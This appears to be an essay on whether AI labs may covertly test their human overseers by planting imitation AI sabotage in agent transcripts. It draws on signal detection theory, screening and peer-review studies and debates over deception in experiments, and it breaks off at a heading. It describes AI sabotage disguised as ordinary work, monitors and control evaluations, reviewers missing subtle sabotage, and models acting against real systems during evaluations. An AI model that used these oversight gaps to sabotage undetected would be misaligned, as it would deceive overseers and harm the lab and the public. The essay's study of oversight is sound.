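# The ethics of deceiving human staff in AI safety tests

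## Human overseers at AI labs and how they can be tested

Companies that build advanced AI systems (AI labs) employ overseers, people whose job includes checking what those systems do. Overseers read records of the systems' work, review the code the systems write, approve or refuse risky steps, and examine new models before release. Among other things, labs want overseers to catch sabotage, in which an AI system deliberately harms its assigned work and disguises the harm as ordinary output.

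Confirmed cases of AI sabotage are few, and sabotage that everybody misses leaves no record, so a lab cannot learn from experience how good its overseers are. It can instead slip harmless imitations of sabotage into their ordinary work and count how many they catch. This test is most realistic if the overseers haven't been told about it. But then the lab is withholding information from its staff about part of their job, and may be deceiving them (people dispute whether silence alone counts as deception). The ethical question is whether a lab may ever do this and, if so, when and on what terms.

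### What overseers do

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do much of the work inside a lab. Each agent leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record of what it did. Other AI models, known as monitors, scan the transcripts and flag whatever looks suspicious. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI.

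Human overseers at AI labs see only a small fraction of AI transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gathers the labs' own figures. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts go to a human.

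Code review has become similarly lopsided. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also listed informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards, so almost any employee who works with the models is a part-time overseer, even without "reviewer" in their job title.

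Other overseers act as gatekeepers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments (the practice settings in which a model learns by trial and error), then restarted most of them but kept some closed until somebody could review them by hand. Gatekeepers also have to stop activity that is already under way, and they can be slow to do so. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

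Finally, some overseers audit a new model before its release, looking for signs that it would work against its users or its developer.

### Why the human part goes unmeasured

Labs and outside researchers use control evaluations to test whether safeguards would hold if an AI were working against its developers. Usually one team makes a model attempt some harm in a mock-up of real work, and another team tries to stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute sets out a research programme for such tests in *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*.

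Human reviewers are hard to include in tests of AI safeguards. An experimenter can assume that reviewers always judge correctly, or can have another model play the reviewer. Either way, the result depends on a guess about how accurate real reviewers are. Suppose a monitor sends 90 of 100 attacks to a human reviewer. The safeguards stop 90 attacks if the reviewer is perfect, but only 45 if the reviewer misses half.

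Using real people as reviewers is better, and AISI calls for such trials. It also points out that auditors at work find it hard to stay attentive because nearly everything they see is fine, whereas volunteers who have come to look for sabotage expect to find some. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that labs report the share of staged attacks their oversight catches, but concede that a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight a lab achieves in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found the same gap in the wider literature, where most empirical studies use artificial checking tasks and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work.

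A lab can't rely on its reviewers to judge how well they are doing. In the controlled study behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that did not show. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects.

### Open, blinded and covert

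The tests a lab can run on its human overseers differ mainly in what the participants know. In an open exercise, participants know during the test that they are being tested. A lab might tell its on-call reviewers that a drill will take place on Thursday afternoon, send them an invented alarm about a misbehaving agent, and time how long they take to shut it down. This tests whether the reviewers know the procedure and whether the off switch works, but it reveals little about whether they would notice a problem without advance warning.

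A blinded exercise is an open exercise in which participants know they are being tested but not which items are planted. A planted item is a harmless imitation of sabotage that the tester places among an overseer's work to see whether the overseer catches it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blinded exercise that Anthropic ran in January 2026, in which the items were whole models. The team prepared five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. An automated auditor put them through a lightweight version of the company's usual pre-release audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

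The people who trained the models knew which ones were saboteurs. The human auditor, Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, knew that this was a game and that some of the models were saboteurs, but not which ones. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost when the program summarized thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

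That is decent evidence that a person adds something to an automated audit, though the test covered only five models. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that there were three saboteurs. The saboteurs were also overt, meaning that they had not been trained to hide what they were doing. And Bowman spent two hours specifically looking for saboteurs, which is similar to a pre-release audit but not to routine monitoring, where a reviewer may have been reading flagged transcripts for months.

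Forewarned people do much worse when the sabotage is subtle. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert stood in for a hostile AI. The expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with the aim of reaching a false conclusion, producing 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes, the full record and AI assistance for each. They were told that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

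An overseer's test results need both a miss rate, which is the share of harmful items the overseer lets through, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items the overseer flags. Each auditor gave a probability of sabotage, so both rates depend on the threshold for counting a record as flagged. At a threshold of 54%, the auditors missed 49% of the sabotaged records and flagged 31% of the honest ones. At 30%, they missed only 18% but flagged 73%. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance.

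Neither rate means much without the other, or without some idea of how common sabotage is. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only one record in a hundred were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would point to real sabotage. This assumes that the rates would stay the same, but people who expect sabotage half the time probably read differently from people who haven't seen any for months. An exercise that tells participants the odds can't be used to measure that difference.

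The best AI auditors in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, ranked a sabotaged record above an honest one about 74% and 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the humans. More AI monitoring may not make up for weak human review, because monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. As long as labs name human review as a safeguard, it also matters how much that review catches.

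In a covert test, participants do not know while it runs that they are being tested. Covert tests can be hard to distinguish from blinded exercises. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often they spot them. Screeners soon learn that this happens, but they never know whether the next bag will have a fictitious weapon. A lab that told new reviewers "we sometimes plant things" and then said nothing more about it for a year would be running a similarly ambiguous test.

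### Ten reviewers and fifty imitations

A hypothetical lab has ten reviewers who read 10,000 transcripts a year between them, or about four each per working day. Perhaps one of the 10,000 contains real sabotage. (Anthropic's 50 a week comes to 2,600 a year, so the example is exaggerated, but not wildly.) If the lab waits for real cases, it gets at best one observation a year of how its reviewers handle sabotage. If they miss the real case, it gets none, because nobody will know they missed it. So the lab considers planting 50 imitations over the year without telling the reviewers. Each reviewer would see about five, and about one transcript in 200 would be fake.

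If the reviewers miss 15 of the 50, the estimated miss rate is 30%, and with a sample of that size the true rate is plausibly between 19% and 44%. This estimate is rough, but it is good enough for the lab to decide whether it can rely on human review or needs another safeguard to back it up. The lab can also calculate the false alarm rate from the ordinary transcripts with little extra work. If the reviewers wrongly flag 200 of those, the rate is 2%.

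The same test reveals next to nothing about any one reviewer. Somebody who misses two out of five could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A manager with ten individual scores may be tempted to use them anyway, which is one reason the reviewers have the most direct stake in how the lab runs the test. The lab also withholds information from them and puts their reputation and peace of mind at risk.

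These tests can also affect people who aren't being tested. A planted transcript has to look as though it came from somebody's project, and that person may face awkward questions. If a reviewer raises the alarm, security staff may leave real work to investigate a fake incident. Managers want the test results, but a bad result reflects on them, and they have to keep working with the people they tested. Outsiders can be affected too, since a reviewer who believes that an agent has damaged another company's software might reasonably call that company.

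The public has the largest stake in the reviewers' work, because it bears the harm if sabotage gets through, but it has the least say and can't inspect that work. One example is a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, about incidents in which Anthropic's models acted against real systems during evaluations. The earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The office complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A published miss rate would at least give outsiders a figure to debate.

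### What labs have published

No lab appears to have published a covert test of its own human reviewers. Tests of the systems around them are easier to find. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no comparable test of human reviewers "has yet been run or publicly shared". Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

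The wording "run or publicly shared" is rightly careful. A lab that covertly tested its reviewers would have an obvious reason not to publicize it, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence about what labs do internally.

Labs do experiment on people in other ways. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods on people's behalf in four parallel marketplaces. Only one counted, and the other three existed only for research. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. Another Anthropic trial, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, is more relevant. In 86% of cases, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. However, those people were trial participants rather than reviewers doing their daily work.

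Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs go further by planting flaws across all agent activity and reporting the share that gets past both monitors and humans. Labs would do the same with flawed proposals for major decisions, to see whether the people in charge overrule them. Pistillo and colleagues note that such tests plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. They do not say what a lab should tell the reviewers.

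## What an announced test fails to measure

A lab could avoid deceiving its reviewers by telling them that a test starts on Monday and that some of the transcripts will be fake. But the warning would change how they review, so the lab would learn how they perform when on alert rather than how they normally do.

### What a warning does to a reviewer

Reviewers who know about a test expect to find sabotage, so they read for longer before deciding that a transcript is clean. In ordinary work, a reviewer who has just read a thousand harmless transcripts has good reason to read the next one quickly. Knowing about the test also changes how reviewers interpret ambiguous evidence. If an agent alters a file it had no obvious need to touch, a reviewer will normally put this down to clumsiness, but during an announced test the same change looks like the sabotage they are expecting.

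Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose every transcript leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Harmless transcripts vary in how suspicious they look, and so do sabotaged ones, but the sabotaged ones look worse on average. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′. The reviewer flags everything above a certain level of suspicion. The criterion, c, is how far that level lies above the midpoint between the two averages. Then:

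hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the share of sabotaged transcripts that the reviewer flags (one minus the miss rate), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A fairly skilled reviewer might have d′ = 2. In an announced test where half the transcripts contain sabotage, a sensible criterion is the midpoint, c = 0. The reviewer then catches Φ(1) = 84% of the sabotage and wrongly flags Φ(−1) = 16% of the harmless transcripts. Wrongly flagging one harmless transcript in six is impractical in ordinary work, so the reviewer demands stronger evidence there. At c = 1, with the same skill, they catch Φ(0) = 50% and wrongly flag Φ(−2) = 2.3%. A lab that assumed the same catch rate in ordinary work as in the test would expect 16 of every 100 sabotaged transcripts to get through, when 50 would.

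A strict criterion isn't necessarily a sign of laziness. For a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln(N/K) / d′

where N is the number of harmless transcripts for every sabotaged one, and K is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If half the transcripts contain sabotage and both mistakes cost the same, c = 0. Now take the hypothetical lab where one transcript in 10,000 contains real sabotage, and suppose that missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. N/K is about 10, so c is about 1.15 and the reviewer catches 44%. A conscientious reviewer following the best available rule would miss more than half of the sabotage.

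If announcing a test changed only the reviewers' criterion, a lab could work out its real miss rate without deceiving anyone. It could measure their sensitivity, d′, in an open exercise and take the false alarm rate from its ordinary records, since nearly everything that reviewers read is harmless. A d′ of 2 and a false alarm rate of 2.3% imply a hit rate of 50%. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had a d′ of only about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the threshold. Reviewers with that sensitivity and the same false alarm rate would catch about 4% to 7% of sabotage.

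This shortcut fails if reviewers who don't expect sabotage also become worse at telling it from harmless work, for instance because they skim. Research on rare targets suggests that they do become worse at this.

### People miss what they rarely see

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search artificial X-ray images of luggage. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe describes a similar experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in which volunteers from the general public looked for guns and knives in bags. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and about 40% when only 2% did, although the weapons were the same in both conditions.

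Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, lists US airport screeners and radiologists as examples, along with drivers, who become less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

The study closest to what a lab would do tested radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a Boston hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to Wolfe's article.

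The two readings differed in how often cancer appeared, but radiologists in the later session presumably also knew that no patient was waiting for the result. The gap of 18 percentage points therefore combines the effect of rarity with the effects of all the other differences between an exercise and a working day. This combined gap is the useful one for a lab, because an announced test usually brings both changes at once.

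People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These were people playing a game, so the exact figures mean little for professionals. But the players adjusted to the frequency of each kind of item separately, which does seem relevant. A reviewer who often sees agents cut corners could stay alert to corner-cutting and still miss sabotage.

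People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they adopt a stricter criterion. Their hits and false alarms both fall, and they decide sooner that nothing is there. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes studies in which searchers looked directly at fewer of the objects in each image. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering explained most of the misses. A reviewer who never took in the relevant lines of a transcript can't catch the sabotage in them, however lenient their criterion. So a miss rate calculated from the d′ measured in an announced test and the false alarm rate in ordinary work is probably too low.

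Telling people to concentrate doesn't help much. Wolfe argues that we have surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of our behaviour. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one remedy raised detection of rare targets. It interrupted the work with bursts of frequent targets and gave people feedback on them, but it also raised false alarms.

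However, Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that people who got feedback on their answers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, rarity did not affect the miss rate but increased false alarms, possibly because people who rarely see a target broaden their idea of what counts as one.

Reviewers at AI labs seldom find out what they have missed, which is a problem for the argument here. They do find out about false alarms, because somebody has to look into each flag, and this one-sided feedback should make them more reluctant to flag. Radiologists also tend to learn late, if at all, about a cancer they missed, yet they still missed more of the rare ones. The tendency to miss more of what is rare probably occurs at AI labs too, but its size there is a guess.

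The setting also differs. Airport screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes, while a transcript can take minutes or hours to read. The percentages above should not be applied directly to transcript review.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports already routinely test X-ray screeners with fake threats. Threat image projection merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The screener gets feedback on whether they caught it, and the airport records their hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

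*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites earlier hit rates of about 80% and 90%, and reports an average of 88% at one European airport. Airports use threat image projection partly because it makes threats less rare, which ought to improve detection. The 88% figure comes from screeners who regularly see fictional weapons, so it is weak evidence of how they would do at an airport without the system.

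Some of the images are also easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the weapon with visible flaws or because no attacker would have hidden it that way. A gun lying on top of a small purse is one example. The share was 65% when the software projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for a closed bag. Since unrealistic images should generally be easier to spot, Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. They trust comparisons between screeners more, because those who do well on projected images also do well on a certification test.

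A lab that inserted imitation sabotage into real transcripts could run into the same problem. Reviewers might spot an imitation because the agent's habits change abruptly halfway through a task, or because the sabotage serves no purpose. The lab would then be measuring how well its reviewers recognise fakes. It could use the same remedy and have experienced reviewers rate a sample of imitations for realism before using any. The lab would not have to conceal anything from these reviewers, provided they don't take part in the test.

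### Planted errors in scientific papers

Checking a long transcript is more like reviewing a scientific paper than glancing at an X-ray. Medical editors have tested their reviewers with deliberately flawed papers. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Four groups of reviewers knew they were in a study, and these groups differed in whether they could see who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. A fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study.

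The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The groups did not differ significantly, including the unwitting reviewers and those who had the same instructions but knew about the study. In another trial of peer review, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also found no apparent Hawthorne effect, a change in people's behaviour because they know they are being studied.

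This is evidence against the idea that announcing a test spoils it, but it has two weaknesses. Each of the five groups had only about 44 of the 221 replies, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, peer reviewers expect faults in nearly every manuscript, so knowing about the trial would hardly have changed how many they expected to find. By contrast, announcing a test at an AI lab raises the number of problems staff expect from almost none to some or many.

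The mammography and peer review results suggest that expecting to find something distorts a test more than knowing one is being watched. If so, a lab can avoid much of the ethical difficulty by telling reviewers that it tests them, as long as it doesn't lead them to expect sabotage in whatever they read next.

People who know they are in a study can still perform badly. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, received three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, so they missed about 70%. They knew that the papers were part of a study, according to the original report of the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues,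 2004).

That report also describes how some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. They either assumed that the work must be sound or realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Only 48% of the reviewers considered for the trial were eligible and agreed to join. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). A lab that lets staff decline or abandon an announced test may therefore end up measuring its better reviewers.

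Counting the errors a reviewer reports can also understate how well the reviewer did. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was an unwitting reviewer in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering a fuller review on request. The journal never asked for one. An error count would have scored this as three out of eight, though Greenhalgh had reached the right verdict. A lab can avoid this mistake by scoring the reviewer's decision, because the safeguard has worked if someone stops a sabotaged project after finding one of its five defects.

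### Fifty items are both too few and too many

Suppose the hypothetical lab plants its 50 imitations over a year and the reviewers catch every one. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of 50 catches in a row is (1 − m)^50, which falls to 5% when m is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, then, a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate as high as about 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewers would have to catch 299 items in a row.

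Those calculations also assume that the planted items are a fair sample of real sabotage, but testers can only plant what they can think of. *How did I miss that?*, a paper about chance findings in radiology, reports an experiment in which observers searched for particular objects and, at the same time, for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. Real sabotage is a broad category too, and a reviewer may never have seen its members before. If a lab keeps planting variations on the same few tricks, its reviewers will learn to look for those tricks, and the measured miss rate will fall further than the real one.

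Planting more items makes the estimate more precise but the work less realistic. Planting 50 items alongside one real case would make apparent sabotage about fifty times more common. With 299 items, about 3% of everything the reviewers read that year would be fake. Real cases are more frequent in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so Evans and colleagues could plant cases slowly enough not to raise the frequency markedly. At the hypothetical lab, even one planted item a year would double the frequency, and planting 50 at that rate would take 50 years.

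A planted item changes a reviewer's expectations only if the reviewer notices it. The lab can then admit that the item was fake, which ends the covert test for that reviewer, or say nothing and let the reviewer believe that an agent really did sabotage a colleague's work. Either way, the reviewer will read the next transcript differently. The first item each person sees is therefore the cleanest measurement, and the lab gets only one of these per reviewer.

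### When staff know about tests but not their timing

A lab could instead tell reviewers that it occasionally plants items, without saying when or how many. Reviewers may be unusually alert at first, so the lab might do well to disregard results from the first few months. Over time, their expectations should depend mostly on how often they see something suspicious. The training in the *BMJ* trial is a rough parallel, since trained reviewers found more errors in the second paper, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

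A one-off covert test is meant to measure how reviewers perform when sabotage is almost unheard of, but planting sabotage makes it less rare. A permanent programme of this kind avoids that problem because the planted items become part of ordinary work. If reviewers are more alert because one transcript in 200 is a fake, they are equally alert when a real case arrives, because they can't tell which is which. The measured miss rate then reflects the lab's actual protection, as long as the imitations are realistic and the programme continues at about the same rate.

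Announced testing can also improve that protection. The 2026 paper on probe trials found that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers scattered known targets through the task and gave feedback after each response. Giving this feedback in a covert test would reveal the test. The improvement was largest for the kinds of target the researchers had planted and extended only partly to other kinds, which is another reason to vary the planted targets. Planting targets is not always the best use of effort, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding targets to a simulated screening task did not improve detection compared with having two people read each case.

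A testing programme that staff know about can't measure how good the reviewers were before it began. A lab might have a sound reason to want that baseline, such as checking whether a safety claim it made last year was true or finding out how much the programme has helped. Concealing the tests could provide that baseline, but this is a narrower reason for concealment than a general need for realism, and it largely disappears once the programme is permanent. Even when staff know about the programme, a reviewer may mistake a real alarm for a test, and staff still have to agree to the programme on fair terms.

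### Questions that need no concealment

A lab can learn many of the things it needs to know about its overseers without surprising them. An announced shutdown drill, for example, might reveal the kind of delay that OpenAI disclosed. Staff will respond faster in the drill than they would without warning, but it can still show whether the off switch works.

A lab can answer other questions from existing records, without planting test material. It can count how many transcripts each person reads in an hour and how often they approve a risky step without opening the evidence. It should tell staff that it keeps and uses these records.

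Announced tests are also fairly reliable for comparisons. If a lab wants to know whether a new summary tool helps reviewers, it can give the tool to half of them and run the same announced exercise with everyone. Both halves will be more alert than usual, but the difference between them should still be informative. Schroter and colleagues argued similarly that the artificial setting of their training trial probably affected all the groups equally. The exception would be a tool that helps mainly when people are bored, because an exercise that keeps everyone interested would hide its benefit.

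Finally, an announced test can be conclusive when reviewers do badly. Reviewers who can't find sabotage when they expect it, have time to look and are trying hard are unlikely to find it on an ordinary day. The lab does have to make sure they are trying, because Schroter and colleagues suspected that the artificiality of a trial could make some people put in less effort. If a lab's own reviewers did as badly as the auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the lab would not need a covert test until it had found a way to improve their performance.

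## What counts as deception and the arguments over its use

A lab that wants to know how its reviewers performed before any testing programme existed has to keep something from them. It may only need to withhold a date, or it may need a manager to tell a reviewer that an invented incident is real. Nearly everyone would call the manager's false statement deception, but many people would not say the same of withholding a date. Psychologists and economists, who both run experiments on people, have argued for decades about what counts as deception and whether researchers may ever use it.

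### Where economists and psychologists draw the line

Experimental economists mostly forbid researchers to tell participants anything false, but let them leave things out. The economist John Hey wrote in 1998 that telling people the wrong things is deception, but not telling them things isn't. *Deception in Experiments*, by the psychologist Hertwig and the economist Ortmann, found that psychologists largely agree about the definition. It reviewed 15 studies of how often journal articles used deception. All 15 treated intentional false statements as deception, such as lies about the purpose of an experiment or about who the other participants were. Most did not count a failure to reveal the hypothesis. Even Diana Baumrind, a strict critic of deception, conceded that incomplete disclosure is not intentional deception.

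Researchers disagree, however, about what Hertwig and Ortmann call default assumptions, which are what participants take for granted without being told. For example, people usually assume that an experiment begins only when the experimenter says it does. Some researchers who counted uses of deception included cases where people did not know they were in a study, while others left such cases out.

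A covert test at an AI lab falls into this gap. Reviewers assume the transcripts in their queue record what agents really did, though probably nobody at the lab ever told them so, since there was no need.

Hertwig and Ortmann suggest another way to settle such cases, which is to ask the participants whether they felt misled once they knew everything. If they did, the study would count as deceptive. Hertwig and Ortmann knew of no attempt to apply this definition. A lab could apply it only after a test, which is too late to help decide whether to run the test. The lab could get some idea beforehand of whether people would feel misled by describing the test to former reviewers.

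Universities also disagree about whether withholding information counts as deception. The University of Edinburgh's *Guidance on Debriefing & Deception* (2024) states that it "may or may not be considered deception", while the University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) classifies incomplete disclosure as a type of deception.

The larger disagreement is about what researchers may do. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's value justifies the deception and no effective honest method is feasible. The code is under revision, and APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists an August 2026 session on the current draft.

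Economists rarely publish experiments that involve lying, mainly because participants who learn that experimenters lie may stop believing instructions, which would spoil other people's experiments as well. But Gneezy's *Experimental methods*, a 2026 reassessment of the field's rules, quotes Vernon Smith, one of the field's founders, as saying that the "real reason was that it is immoral".

### What researchers and participants find deceptive

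The economists Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven surveyed people who run experiments and people who take part in them. In 2018 they wrote to 1,554 experimental economists and analysed answers from 756. In 2020 they surveyed 445 students from the participant pools of economics labs in Santa Barbara, Arizona and Nottingham. Both groups rated seven practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7 (extremely deceptive).

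| Practice | Economists' average | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Using people's answers for a purpose they don't know about | 3.18 | 3.72 |
| Promising random partners, but drawing them only from a subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Getting unpaid effort from people who don't know they are in an experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 |
| Reporting the average of "a sample" without mentioning that it is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 |
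| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Relying on people to misunderstand the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Passing off actors or scripted computers as ordinary participants | 5.33 | 4.20 |

The economists' ratings follow Hey's rule only loosely. The promise of random partners is misleading at best, yet they rated it among the least deceptive practices, presumably because it makes little difference to anyone.

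The result in the third row matters more for a lab. Economists saw little deception in experimenting on people who don't know about it, while students rated this the most deceptive of the seven practices. Both groups also rated how appropriate each practice would be if the question mattered and there was no other good way to answer it. Economists rated unwitting participation highest (5.25 out of 7), and students rated it lowest (4.67).

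Students rated deceiving participants in general as much less unethical than economists did (an average of 2.75 against 4.68), so they were not simply stricter. Some of their dislike of unwitting participation may have been about working unpaid, which would not apply to salaried reviewers. Still, managers who design a covert test are in the economists' position and could easily underestimate how deceptive it will seem to the people they test. The survey also did not cover people with a job at stake, as staff in a covert test may have.

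### Is the economists' line consistent?

The philosopher Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, argues that economists' own reasoning should lead them to ban misleading silence as well. Their reasoning, which Hersch calls the argument from public bads, is roughly that participants who know other experimenters have lied will partly disbelieve what an experimenter tells them. The experimenter then no longer knows what they believe, and so can't tell what their behaviour reveals about their preferences.

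Someone who has to split $10 with a stranger in another room may keep it all because they are selfish or because they suspect that the stranger does not exist.

This argument also applies when experimenters mislead participants without saying anything false. Hersch points out that misleading but true statements could make participants just as suspicious as false ones, and that economists publish experiments that use them. In one, Ball and colleagues studied the effects of social status by awarding gold stars based on an economics quiz. They added up the numbers each participant had written as answers, and gave stars sometimes to those with the highest totals and sometimes to those with the lowest. They truthfully told participants that the stars depended on the quiz answers, but the experiment worked only because participants thought the stars were for correct answers.

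In another experiment, James Andreoni told people they would play a game exactly ten times, then surprised them with more rounds. Later researchers also added surprise rounds but left out the word "exactly". They said nothing false, but they still needed participants to believe that the game would end when it seemed to.

To cover such cases, Hersch uses a broader definition by the philosopher James Mahon. Under this definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have or keep a belief that one knows or truly believes to be false, by bringing about evidence for it. Hersch also draws on the economist Michał Krawczyk, who considers an omission deceptive if the researcher intentionally leaves out relevant information that people may want, those people don't know anything is missing, and the information would probably have changed what they did or made them less willing to take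 part.

Economists could reply that they have to draw the line somewhere, and that the present rule may happen to permit enough deception for useful research but not enough to destroy participants' trust. Hersch doubts that a distinction between kinds of statement would coincide with the point at which distrust becomes a serious problem, but accepts that this is an empirical question.

There is a better reply, I think it is fair to say, in a distinction that Hersch makes only in passing.

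After one surprise restart, people may expect another without doubting anything else, or they may stop trusting experimenters altogether. Silence seems more likely to cause the first reaction and lying the second. People who learn that a lab leaves things out can still ask questions and rely on what it says, but they cannot do so once they learn that it lies. A ban on lying is also easier to enforce, since nobody can disclose everything but anyone can compare a written statement with the facts. These are good reasons for an AI lab to treat lies as worse than silence, though silence can still do harm.

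Gneezy is more permissive than most economists. To distinguish lying from deceiving, Gneezy gives the example of a 58-year-old man who tells a stranger that his age is closer to 50 than to 40. The statement is true, but the stranger may conclude that he is in his late forties. Economists tolerate a good deal of this kind of deception, and sometimes lies. In audit studies, for example, researchers send people to pose as car buyers or job applicants to test whether sellers and employers discriminate. Sellers lose time they could have spent with real customers.

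Gneezy takes such exceptions as evidence that the norm now rests on the need to keep participants' trust, not on ethics. That seems too quick, because economists might sincerely object to lying and still think that exposing discrimination is important enough to justify it. Gneezy recommends keeping the strict rule in physical labs, which have a reputation to protect, and forbidding only outright lies online, where participants often meet other researchers' deceptions anyway. On this reasoning, an AI lab should follow the strict rule, because it tests the same few people repeatedly and they know who is responsible.

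### From silence to a lie

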